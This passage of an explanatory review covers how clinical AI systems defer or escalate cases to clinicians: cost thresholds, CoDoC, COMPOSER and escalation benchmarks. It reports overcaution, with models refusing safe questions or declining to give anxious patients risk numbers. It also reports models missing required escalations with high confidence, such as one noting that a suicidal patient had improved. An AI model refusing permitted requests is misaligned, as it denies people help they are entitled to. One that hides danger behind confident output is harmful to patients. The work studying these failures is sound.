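The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general form of this comparison in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a character or reject it for a person to read. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and t for a rejection, the machine minimizes its expected penalty by rejecting whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − t. When the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the machine should answer only if that probability is at least 90%.

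The medical rule differs from this simple version because some errors do far more harm than others and the person who takes over can also be wrong. A single confidence threshold ignores the difference in harm. Suppose a hospital sends X-rays to a radiologist only when the model's confidence is below 99%. An X-ray with a 99.5% chance of being normal and a 0.5% chance of showing serious disease would skip review, even though, with the costs above, the expected benefit of a review would be 4.5 times its cost. The radiologist would still have to review an X-ray for which the model gives similar probabilities to two harmless findings that need no treatment.

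### Who should choose the cost ratio

The software's accuracy figures can't determine the ratio of C to r, because C puts a value on a death or a late cancer diagnosis, and r includes the wait that a review imposes on other patients. Clinicians can estimate how much a delay worsens a disease, but deciding how many needless reviews are worth doing to avoid one death is an ethical question. The people affected also have different interests, since patients suffer the misses, the hospital pays for the reviews, and a supplier that advertises a reduced workload benefits from a low ratio. There is therefore a good case for having the clinicians who run the service choose the ratio with patients and publish it.

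Every review threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a review is, even if nobody chose that ratio. With s at 0.9, a threshold of 1% implies that a miss is about 111 times as bad as a review. Qiu and colleagues' target of 95% correct, which they checked with the Wilson bound, allows one error in 20 accepted cases. If every error were a serious miss, that target would make sense only if a miss were at most about 22 times as bad as a review.

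A hospital that buys a language model may unknowingly adopt its supplier's ratio of unnecessary interventions to missed ones. A Russian press report, *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), describes a study in which Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six commercial models. The researchers wrote 225 scenarios, pairing patients who did not need a test or treatment with similar patients who did. Overall, the models recommended an unnecessary intervention in 5.4% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 0.6%. Most of the unnecessary recommendations were for thyroid ultrasound and routine heart tracings, and two American medical bodies disagree about small thyroid nodules. In the same disputed situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80%. The models answered single written prompts, so the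 rates may differ in real consultations, but the gap is evidence that a hospital's choice of model can also set its policy on testing.

### Learning when the clinician would do better

The rules so far use one average figure for the reviewer. Learned deferral, or "learning to defer" in computer science, also estimates whether a clinician is likely to do better than the model on each case. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a diagnosis on a kind of scan where clinicians are right 55% of the time. The model's confidence is low, but handing the case to a clinician would probably reduce the chance of a correct diagnosis. On another kind of scan, the model is right 90% of the time and clinicians 99%, so deferral may help even though the model's confidence seems high.

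Let m(x) be the model's decision on case x, h the clinician's decision and y the truth. L is the cost of a decision given the truth, and d(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the deferral policy that minimises the average of

(1 − d(x)) × L(m(x), y) + d(x) × [L(h, y) + r].

The total loss includes the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the clinician's errors and time on the cases it hands over. The best policy defers a case when the clinician's expected loss plus r, the penalty for the clinician's time, is below the model's expected loss. To learn this policy, the system needs past cases with the model's output, a clinician's independent decision and a reliable diagnosis. If the training data combine many clinicians, the policy reflects their average performance, which may differ from that of the clinician on duty.

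### CoDoC

An influential early example in medical imaging is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which became a *Nature Medicine* article in 2023. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, CoDoC needs three inputs for each training case: the diagnostic model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or later follow-up. It needs no images, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings.

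CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how the clinician's and the model's accuracy vary with the model's score. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between finding disease and avoiding false alarms. With λ as the weight on sensitivity, the goal is to maximise

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

for the model and clinicians together. Take a score z at which the model would clear a woman's mammogram. Deferring at that score gains the cancers that a clinician would catch and adds the healthy women whom the clinician would recall. Deferral is therefore better when

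λ × P(z and recall | cancer) > (1 − λ) × P(z and recall | no cancer),

where "recall" is the clinician's decision. At scores where the model would recall the woman, deferring instead removes the false alarms that a clinician would dismiss, and loses the cancers that the clinician would dismiss with them. The objective has no term for the cost of a reading, so any saving in workload is a by-product.

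When the training data contain few cancers, many thresholds fit equally well, and a simple search picks one arbitrarily. CoDoC removes these ties by smoothing the estimated probabilities across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped in a small American data set and made almost no difference in large ones.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Compared with standard English screening, which uses two readers and arbitration where needed, Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives and found as many cancers, while readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint's main table gives a specificity of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC, which implies about a fifth fewer false positives, so the 25% may come from a slightly different setting.

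On chest X-rays from Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial products for detecting tuberculosis, but not the two strongest, which were far better than the radiologists. The researchers then trained a more flexible version on the test cases themselves to find the most that any deferral based on the model's score could achieve. Even that version hardly improved on the two products alone. A hospital can run the same check before paying radiologists to take over cases on which they would do no better than the AI.

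All of these tests used stored readings, and DeepMind calls the clinical settings hypothetical. The radiologists did not know that software would later select some of their cases. They might read cases differently if they received only the selected ones, and stored readings can't show whether they would.

Later work has applied learned deferral to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* uses it to grade liver scarring and reports that radiologists would need to assess 73.7% to 92.0% fewer scans. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, and learned deferral relies on differences of this kind. SCOUT, by contrast, does not learn an estimate of the clinicians' accuracy.

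### Delegating by written criteria

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that CoDoC relies on confidence alone. They argue that some decisions matter so much that a person should take part even when the model's confidence is high. They propose three routes: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides without seeing a prediction, or the clinician decides with the AI's help. A team of developers and clinicians would write the criteria for each route, covering the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the importance of the decision, the model's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the model and the clinicians.

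One worked example is COBIx, a program that examines biopsies of the large bowel, 30% to 40% of which are normal. A quality check first sends blurred or unsuitable slides to a pathologist. Biopsies from patients who may have graft-versus-host disease, a transplant complication that the program has not learned to detect, also go to a pathologist. If the program is confident that a biopsy is abnormal, the pathologist reads it with the program's support. If it is not confident, the pathologist can choose whether to see its prediction. The program may report a biopsy without a pathologist only when it is confident that the tissue is normal and the doctor who examined the bowel also saw nothing wrong.

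The requirement for a normal examination fits the cost rule, because the examination changes p. Suppose, with invented figures, that a "confident normal" result leaves a 0.2% chance of serious disease. If an abnormal examination is 20 times as common in patients with serious disease as in others, it raises that chance to about 3.9%. If a normal examination is a fifth as common in patients with serious disease as in others, it lowers the chance to about 0.04%. With a review threshold of 0.11%, a case with an abnormal examination would go to a pathologist, while one with the same image score and a normal examination would be reported automatically. The calculation assumes that the program and the examining doctor don't tend to miss the same disease.

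Jia and colleagues argue for a design but do not report a trial of the full workflow. They acknowledge that the saving may be smaller than the number of cleared cases suggests, because pathologists already read normal biopsies quickly. Trainees would also see fewer normal cases, which could distort their sense of what normal looks like and lead to overdiagnosis. They argue that the AI-only route would stop clinicians taking the blame for the software's errors, but admit that liability might pass to the clinicians who audit cases for the manufacturer. Two of the authors co-founded Histofy, and one of them, Simon Graham, is the first author of the paper that introduced the COBIx algorithm.

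### When declining to answer has a cost

When a language model abstains, the patient may get no advice from anyone, so the threshold has to account for the loss from not answering. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from a wrong answer and A the loss from giving none. Abstaining is better when (1 − q) × L > A. If a clinician takes the case, A is roughly the cost of the review plus the harm from the clinician's own errors. If nobody does, A is the harm from having no advice, which can be large.

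ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports a study that gives some idea of how much harm inaction can cause. Researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models, now mostly outdated, on 100 real requests from doctors for specialist advice, and 29 specialists rated the possible actions. A dummy program that always recommended doing nothing caused severe harm in one in 3.5 cases. The worst real model did so in one in 4.5, and the best in one in 11.5. Safety was highest at moderate caution. GPT-5's advice became safer when the researchers told it to be less cautious, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's became less safe when they told it to be more cautious. Advising a doctor to do nothing differs slightly from declining to advise, but either can leave the patient without care.

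*When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare that ends with a decision-theoretic account, separates two reasons for a model to abstain. The model may be too uncertain, or its answer may be dangerous even if accurate. The harm an error would cause is most directly relevant to the first reason. The second often leads to rules about topics. For example, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* explains that Claude Fable 5 detects requests related to biology or chemistry and passes them to an older model. The paper adds that researchers in medicine rarely measure refusals of questions that are safe to answer.

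The review also finds that most methods use a separate tool to decide when a model should abstain. There is good reason to keep the cost ratio in that tool rather than in the model's prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that leading models changed neither their stated confidence nor their decisions about whether to answer. A hospital that writes "a missed heart attack is 1,000 times worse than a needless review" into a prompt can't assume the model will act on it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely on medical multiple-choice questions, while larger models and elaborate prompts helped little. But the strongest models in Philipp and colleagues' marking study had such an option and never used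 it.

Benchmarks that reward abstention also set a ratio between the penalty for an error and the reward for a right answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) makes this ratio explicit by deriving its score from a model of the gains and losses of answering or abstaining. RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". A fully confident answer therefore scores better on average than abstaining if its chance of being right is above 50%. If an error lost 99 times as many points as a right answer earned, that threshold would be 99%. Claude Fable 5 led the models with 758 of 2,000 points,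 against 988.7 for the radiologists, but a harsher penalty might change that ranking.

### Why a threshold fails somewhere else

The right threshold depends on a hospital's patients, machines and staff. Prevalence has the most predictable effect. Suppose a model gives correct probabilities at a hospital where 1% of patients are ill, and a second hospital, where 5% are ill, starts using it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds of illness at every score are about 5.2 times higher in the second hospital. A patient there with a score of 0.11% has a true risk of about 0.58%. To review everyone whose true risk is above 0.11%, the second hospital would have to review everyone with a score above about 0.02%.

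In CoDoC's objective, the penalty for a missed cancer relative to a false alarm also depends on prevalence. With equal weights on sensitivity and specificity, a missed cancer counts 99 times as much as a false alarm where 1% of women have cancer, but only 19 times as much where 5% do. A hospital that copies λ from a site with a different prevalence will therefore weigh the two errors differently.

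A new scanner can change the model's scores, and a simple correction for prevalence will not fix that, so the hospital needs local cases with known diagnoses. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their British and American mammography model to a new American centre, its accuracy fell. They retrained only the deferral component on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers, and the combined system again did better than either the model or the radiologists alone. They also claim success with only 40 local cases. At that centre's cancer rate, 40 random cases would contain less than one cancer on average, so the sample was presumably selected. DeepMind calls a "few hundred" examples typical, but 300 random cases would contain only about five cancers, which is very little data for learning when radiologists miss them.

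Changes in staff affect reader sensitivity, s. If experienced readers leave and s falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the cost rule moves the threshold from 0.11% to 0.17%, but a learned system will keep deferring cases as if the former readers were still there. CoDoC improved sensitivity or specificity for every previously unseen reader in the British test set, but those readers worked in the same screening programme as the ones it had learned from. A hospital with a different kind of staff would have to test this again.

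### One threshold for different groups of patients

A single threshold can treat groups unequally if the model is less well calibrated for one of them. Suppose the model understates the odds of disease threefold in one group. With a threshold of 0.11%, patients in that group are not reviewed until their true risk reaches 0.33%, while everyone else is reviewed at 0.11%.

Even when risk scores are perfectly calibrated, a single threshold can miss a much larger share of serious cases in one group than in another. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 older and 10,000 younger patients, with 9,000 in each group at 0.1% risk. The other 1,000 have a risk of 9.1% among the older patients and 1.1% among the younger. A threshold of 0.11% sends 1,000 people from each group to review and leaves nine serious cases unreviewed in each. Those nine are 9% of the 100 serious cases among the older patients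 but 45% of the 20 among the younger. This result is correct under the cost rule, because a review at a given risk prevents the same expected harm in either group. To catch the same share of serious cases in both groups, the hospital would need a lower threshold for younger patients and many more reviews. Choosing between equal thresholds and equal shares of cases caught is part of the same ethical choice as setting the cost ratio.

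The reviewer's sensitivity, s, can make the inequality worse. If clinicians recognise a disease less reliably in one group, s is lower there and the formula raises the threshold, so that group gets fewer reviews. Learned deferral can copy this pattern from past decisions. It may also underestimate the harm, because patients whose illnesses nobody looked for appear healthy in the records. It may be better to send these cases to a more skilled reviewer, which raises s.

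Deferral can also reduce a model's shortfall in a particular group of patients. In the British mammograms, the diagnostic model raised significantly more false alarms than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of their cases, although it had no information about age. This eliminated much of the excess in false alarms but did not outperform the reader.

How a patient words a question can affect whether a language model answers it. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would translate phrases about medical risk into numbers. The models declined more often when the wording was anxious or the condition severe, so the patients with the most reason to ask were less likely to get a number.

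## How red flags, unfamiliar inputs and missing information trigger escalation

A review threshold relies on the model's score, so it can miss a dangerous case scored as low risk with high confidence. This can happen when the training data included no similar patients or the record lacks a crucial fact. Exception rules, such as the laboratories' rule for critical values, are meant to catch these cases.

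### Confident and wrong

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how language models handle such cases. Each of its 400 synthetic episodes is a transcript with background, an earlier record, new information and a request. The model must answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate, and state its confidence between 0 and 1.

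The researchers wrote 40 scenarios by hand, ten for each of four tasks: updating a clinical note, answering from supplied evidence, replying to a patient's message and routing a call to a nurse line. Every scenario appears in two wordings and five variants. The clean variant is complete and unambiguous. Each of the other four removes a fact needed for the decision, adds an outdated summary, adds a contradiction or adds a danger sign after the request. A single author decided which actions were right, and no clinician checked those decisions, so the results measure agreement with one person's policy.

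The team ran five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They prompted the models to check for missing, outdated and conflicting information and for danger signs, and stated in the prompt that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one. Of the 320 test episodes, 100 required escalation. The table gives the share of acceptable actions in each variant, then the share of required escalations the model missed.

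| Model | Clean | Missing fact | Outdated summary | Contradiction | Late danger sign | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |

Qwen3-1.7B answers nearly everything, so it looks competent on clean episodes, where a plain answer is usually correct. But it also answered 91% of the episodes that called for escalation.

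Stated confidence did little to identify these errors. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The probability that a wrong decision carried lower confidence than a right one was 0.48 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a policy that used confidence alone, it did not change any model's actions.

In one episode, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after a visit, and Qwen3-1.7B was asked to write up the visit. It wrote that the patient had improved, with a confidence of 0.90. That figure may have reflected how easy the note was to write and not the risk disclosed in the patient's message, which was outside the task.

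### Asking for a fact, abstaining and escalating

When an AI system's answer is uncertain, the system can ask for more information, abstain or escalate. Asking keeps the case open while someone supplies a specific fact, which is reasonable if the fact is obtainable and the patient can wait. Abstaining withholds the answer but doesn't by itself bring in anyone else. Escalating makes a person responsible for the case immediately.

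If a patient requests more levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, without giving the dose, the system should ask for it. If the available information also includes palpitations, tremor and weight loss, the patient may have too much thyroid hormone, and the system should alert a clinician immediately. Gemma-3-4B listed these symptoms in its explanation but asked for clarification instead of escalating. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that required escalation and escalated 10%. An evaluation that counted every cautious response as safe would rate Llama-3.2-3B well, even though most of these patients would still be waiting for a clinician.

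The safety prompt, which added a checklist and a warning, could make a model miss more of the required escalations. Gemma-3-4B caught 64% of them with neutral instructions but only 52% with the safety prompt, because the prompt led it to ask questions instead of escalating. The same prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 52% to 68%.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how newer models choose between asking for more information and handing over to a clinician. The study used 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician, without knowing how much evidence remained. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini made a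 diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more in half of them.

The researchers then tested whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 situations, they compared the effect of the item Qwen had requested with that of a random item from the same patient's record. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations with the requested item and 57.1% with the random one, and a correct diagnosis in 43.8% and 38.1%. Both differences could be due to chance. The requested item seems to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but the diagnoses it made were about equally accurate either way (64.8% and 66.7%).

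Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only the options to diagnose or abstain. It made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. When it could also ask or defer, 14 of the 32 errors became a correct diagnosis or a referral, but it no longer made 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. It also correctly diagnosed 15 cases in which it had previously abstained. Losing a correct automatic diagnosis is not necessarily harmful, since a clinician may reach the same one, but it adds work. The data set doesn't label the right action for each case, so the experiment can't establish when Qwen should have asked.

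These results favour limiting the use of questions. Each question should have a deadline, and the case should go to a person if no answer arrives by then or if the answer does not resolve the uncertainty.

### Seven exceptions and their default actions

The defaults below are a reasonable starting point, which each service would adapt to its patients.

| Exception | Detector | Default action |
|---|---|---|
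| Red-flag symptom or value | A list of phrases and limits, checked separately from the model | Escalate at once, whatever the confidence |
| Unfamiliar or poor-quality input | Comparison with known cases; quality checks | Withhold the output; repeat a poor image or reading, and send an unfamiliar case to a clinician |
| Missing fact | A list of the facts each decision requires | Ask, with a deadline; escalate if waiting is unsafe |
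| Conflicting sources | Comparison of entries about the same fact | Check the source or repeat the test; escalate if either version would be dangerous |
| Stale record | An age limit for each kind of information | Obtain a current value before acting |
| Late danger sign | A new check whenever information arrives | Stop the pending action and escalate |
| Technical failure or absent reviewer | An outside monitor; a timer on each handover | Return to ordinary care; pass the case to another named person |

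When a model mishandles a red flag, it typically describes the danger but does not act on it. Several models in the benchmark treated chest tightness on exertion in a 58-year-old smoker, a classic warning of a heart attack, as a scheduling request. A separate rule avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it covers only the dangers that someone has listed.

An input is often called out-of-distribution if it differs from the cases used to build and test the system. The usual detector measures how closely a new case resembles known ones. It can miss a new disease that produces ordinary-looking data, or reject a patient merely because a hospital records things differently. The system also needs a separate quality check so that it can request another image when one of a common condition is blurred, and send a sharp image of an unknown condition to an expert.

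When a necessary fact is missing, a model may assume whatever is usual. Qwen3-4B scored 91% on clean episodes but 28% when a necessary fact was missing. Gemma-3-4B scored 97% on episodes with a missing fact but only 53% on clean ones, so much of its success seems to come from being cautious in general.

Contradictions were the hardest variant for the two smaller Qwen models. In one episode, a clinician wanted to give a patient potassium because the morning's level was low, at 3.1 mmol/L. A newer result was high, at 5.9, with a note that blood cells might have burst in the tube and released potassium. If the patient's level really was high, more potassium could disturb their heart rhythm. Gemma-3-4B identified the danger and abstained, with a confidence of 0.95. Under the benchmark's policy, it should have escalated the case, because abstaining alone would not ensure that anyone repeated the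 test or stopped the order.

The larger Qwen models had almost no trouble with outdated summaries. The benchmark may make this exception easy, though, because each of these episodes also contains the newer fact. In a real record the old entry may be the only one, so the system has to check its date because it has nothing to compare it with.

A system that assesses a case once and closes it will miss a danger sign that arrives later. In the benchmark, the sign is in the transcript before the model responds. In a hospital, it may arrive after a reply has been queued, so the system has to check again before sending the message.

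The remaining exception is an outage of the service itself. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital's alert system for severe infection, was working 99.34% of the time in a six-month pilot. That still leaves roughly 29 hours of downtime, during which staff might take the lack of alerts as reassurance.

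*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that clinical models should assess their own uncertainty, context and ethical alignment and call in a human when something is wrong. The proposal has not been tested empirically. It would also need an outside monitor, because crashed software can't report its own failure.

People can be unavailable too. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surgical wards where the median time to acknowledge an alert was more than 100 minutes. An escalation is complete only when somebody accepts the case, so the timer should run until then.

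### A rule-based controller for language models

Zheng and colleagues tried to correct the missed escalations with a small program that checks the model's chosen action. They gave 1 point for each correct decision to escalate or not, and deducted 1 for an unnecessary escalation and 5 for a missed one. Under this scheme, escalating gives a higher expected score only when a case has more than a 25% chance of needing it. That threshold is far higher than the 0.11% worked out earlier for review, because the scheme penalizes misses less heavily. The researchers say the 5:1 ratio does not estimate clinical harm.

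Escalating all 320 test episodes would average −0.375 points. Under the safety prompt, Qwen3-1.7B averaged −0.82 and Llama-3.2-3B averaged −0.69, so both did worse than escalating every episode without triage.

The controller calculates a risk score:

R = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × C + w_m × M + w_h × H

C, M and H are each 0 or 1. C is 1 if the program finds wording that suggests a conflict, M if it finds signs of missing information, and H if it finds a red-flag phrase. If R reaches an upper threshold, the controller escalates. If R lies between a lower threshold and the upper one, and the model chose to answer, the controller makes it ask for clarification instead. Otherwise the controller keeps the model's action. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds on 80 separate episodes.

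As an invented example, suppose w_u and w_m are 0.25, w_c is 0.5, w_h is 1, and the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. A model that is 90% confident contributes 0.025 to R. A red-flag phrase raises R to 1.025, so the case goes to a human despite the model's confidence. If the only warning is a missing fact, R is 0.275 and the system asks for it.

With the controller, missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, and the average score rose to between 0.45 and 0.54. The controller correctly avoided escalating 83% to 93% of the other episodes. Without confidence as an input, it scored as well for four models and better for the fifth. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B behave very differently on their own, but with the controller they had identical rates of caught and unnecessary escalations. This suggests that the word patterns determined most of the decisions.

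The gain also depends on how the benchmark is scored. Some episodes had more than one acceptable action, and when these were excluded, the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained nothing. If the penalty for a missed escalation is 20 points instead of 5, that model's average score with the controller is −0.675, so sending everything to a human would be better. With thresholds tuned on three tasks and applied to the fourth, the controller missed up to half of the required escalations.

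Its greatest weakness is its limited vocabulary. The researchers took 30 phrases that triggered the detectors and wrote a paraphrase of each, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath" and "unspecified" for "not stated". Recall, the share of danger cues that the detectors recognised, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The researchers had chosen paraphrases that avoided the detectors' patterns, so this result doesn't measure how often the detectors would miss cues in real notes. Still, a safety rule that misses a medical term as common as "dyspnea" is not ready for a clinic.

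Matching phrases by meaning helped unevenly. A model that compares phrases using vectors that represent their meaning recognised 90% of the paraphrased red flags, 60% of the conflicts and 30% of the missing facts. The test contained no harmless phrases, so the model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

The detectors also fired when they should not have, including on "no blisters" and on suicidal thoughts that a patient denied or had only had in the past. One pattern meant to detect a numb arm matched letters inside "pharmacy, lot number". Each such error would send routine work to a clinician.

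### COMPOSER: withholding a prediction for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, handles unfamiliar cases and has run in two emergency departments. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The model estimates the risk of sepsis every hour from 34 changing measurements, such as heart rate and blood results, and six background facts (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

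The model first reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each value by

f(δ) = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24))],

where δ is the measurement's age in hours and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. With α at 1, a new reading counts in full, a day-old one at 54% and a two-day-old one at 24%. The values are standardised so that zero is the average, which means that an ageing measurement drifts towards average. An old normal result thus stops offering much reassurance, but an old alarming one fades as well, so the weighting does not replace a new test.

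COMPOSER then compares the patient with two reference sets of past patient-hours, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set, it adds up the new case's similarity to the members and calculates the share of members that fit the set no better than the new case does. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, the model labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. For example, if only 30 of 1,000 septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the share for that set is 3%, but the patient still gets a score if the share for the other set is 20%.

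Here, conformal prediction tests whether the model should make a prediction at all, rather than producing a set of diagnoses as described earlier. The developers chose reference examples by how many measurements each was missing and how wrong the model had been about it, with more weight on finding sepsis than on avoiding false alarms.

Across more than six million patient-hours, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the non-septic hours and 8% of the septic ones indeterminate. In a typical patient group, about 1% of septic patients had all their septic hours labelled this way. At a second hospital's intensive care unit, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network, or about one an hour instead of six in a 20-bed unit. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the check for unfamiliar cases, because the two networks differ in other ways too.

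When COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate, it abstains without escalating, so no alarm sounds. This spares nurses some alarms, but it is safe only if they keep looking for sepsis as they would without the software. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that staff might order more blood tests for a patient with many gaps. A rising rate of indeterminate cases could also be a sign to a hospital that the model no longer fits its patients.

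### What happened when the hospital used it

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the model's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 in the five months after it. When a nurse opened the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert showed the main reasons for the model's prediction. Nurses could respond that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose this last option in more than half of their responses. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding, perhaps because each nurse saw fewer than two a month.

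In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model estimated that it would otherwise have been 11.4%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points or about 22 deaths. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the mortality difference depends on the estimate. Some upward adjustment makes sense because the five months fell mostly in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no simultaneous control group and did not examine patients without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. It tested the alert as a whole, so how much the indeterminate label contributed is unknown.

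The alert appeared only when a nurse had the chart open, so it could be delayed for a patient whose chart stayed closed. After someone responded, the system suppressed further alerts for that patient for 8 or 12 hours, which limited repetition but could also hide a later deterioration. The hospital used a dashboard to watch for technical problems by tracking whether the typical value of each input stayed within its expected range. It also checked the model's accuracy every two weeks.

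### Adding a language model for borderline scores

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, COMPOSER-LLM, which looks for more information when the score is close to the alert threshold. A score above 0.75 still triggers an alert directly. When the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever or confusion. A separate calculator uses those signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. The system alerts the nurse if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

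On past cases, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity stayed at about 72%. In a test on live data, with the alerts hidden from staff, 58.2% of alerts were correct. The language model was more useful for finding facts than for judging them. Asking it directly whether a borderline patient had sepsis lowered sensitivity to 34.4%.

The rules for counting alerts favour the new version. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but as false only if the patient did not have sepsis and it ranked first. A patient with heart failure but no sepsis could set off an alert that wasn't counted as false because sepsis ranked third. The study also covered only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so its sensitivity figure excludes anyone the original model rated as low-risk throughout. The language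 model can't help until someone starts writing a note, which may delay borderline alerts.

The hospital switched to the new version in August 2024. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), reports that clinicians responded "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not significant.

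Clinicians rejected a smaller share of alerts after the switch, but they may have rejected more alerts each month. The abstract lists 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the switch and 1,978 in the eight months after it, or about 127 and 247 a month. If the two counts are comparable, clinicians rejected around 35 alerts a month before the switch and 50 after it.

### Concern that rises gradually

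Most of these rules respond to a patient's condition at one moment, whereas a nurse may worry about someone who has been getting slightly worse all afternoon. Subaharan and colleagues tried to represent this on synthetic surgical patients. Their program turns each hour's readings into three numbers between 0 and 1: stability S, urgency U and remaining reserve C. It combines them into a pressure to escalate,

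E = 0.4 × (1 − S) + 0.4 × U + 0.2 × (1 − C),

and escalates when E reaches 0.6. The researchers compared three versions. One uses only the current readings. Another blends 30% of the current reading with 70% of the previous state. The last adds momentum, so that a continuing trend carries the score further.

Memory made the score smoother. The largest change from one hour to the next averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.13 with simple blending and 0.22 with momentum. But memory did not give staff a longer warning. The time between the first sign of concern (E above 0.3) and escalation averaged 2.5 hours without memory, 2.0 with blending and 2.3 with momentum.

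Smoothing can also delay the response to a sudden collapse. Suppose a stable patient's blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing rate all cross their limits in the same hour and stay there. E for the current readings is 0.68, so the version without memory escalates immediately. By the published formulas, the version with momentum escalates at the second hourly reading and simple blending at the seventh. A red-flag rule should therefore use the raw readings, with the smoothed score shown alongside them.

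The momentum version was meant to register deterioration quickly and improvement slowly. The printed formula doesn't do this reliably, because it selects the faster rate whenever any of the three numbers falls, and one of them, urgency, falls when a patient's vital signs improve. The language model did not assess risk and only wrote notes to match the action the program had chosen.

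## Sending low-risk screening images to fewer readers

Every exception rule adds cases to the review queue, so a service that uses these rules has to save its clinicians' time elsewhere. One way is to send scans that look low-risk to fewer readers, and the strongest trial evidence on this comes from breast screening. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, yet in most European programmes two radiologists read every one.

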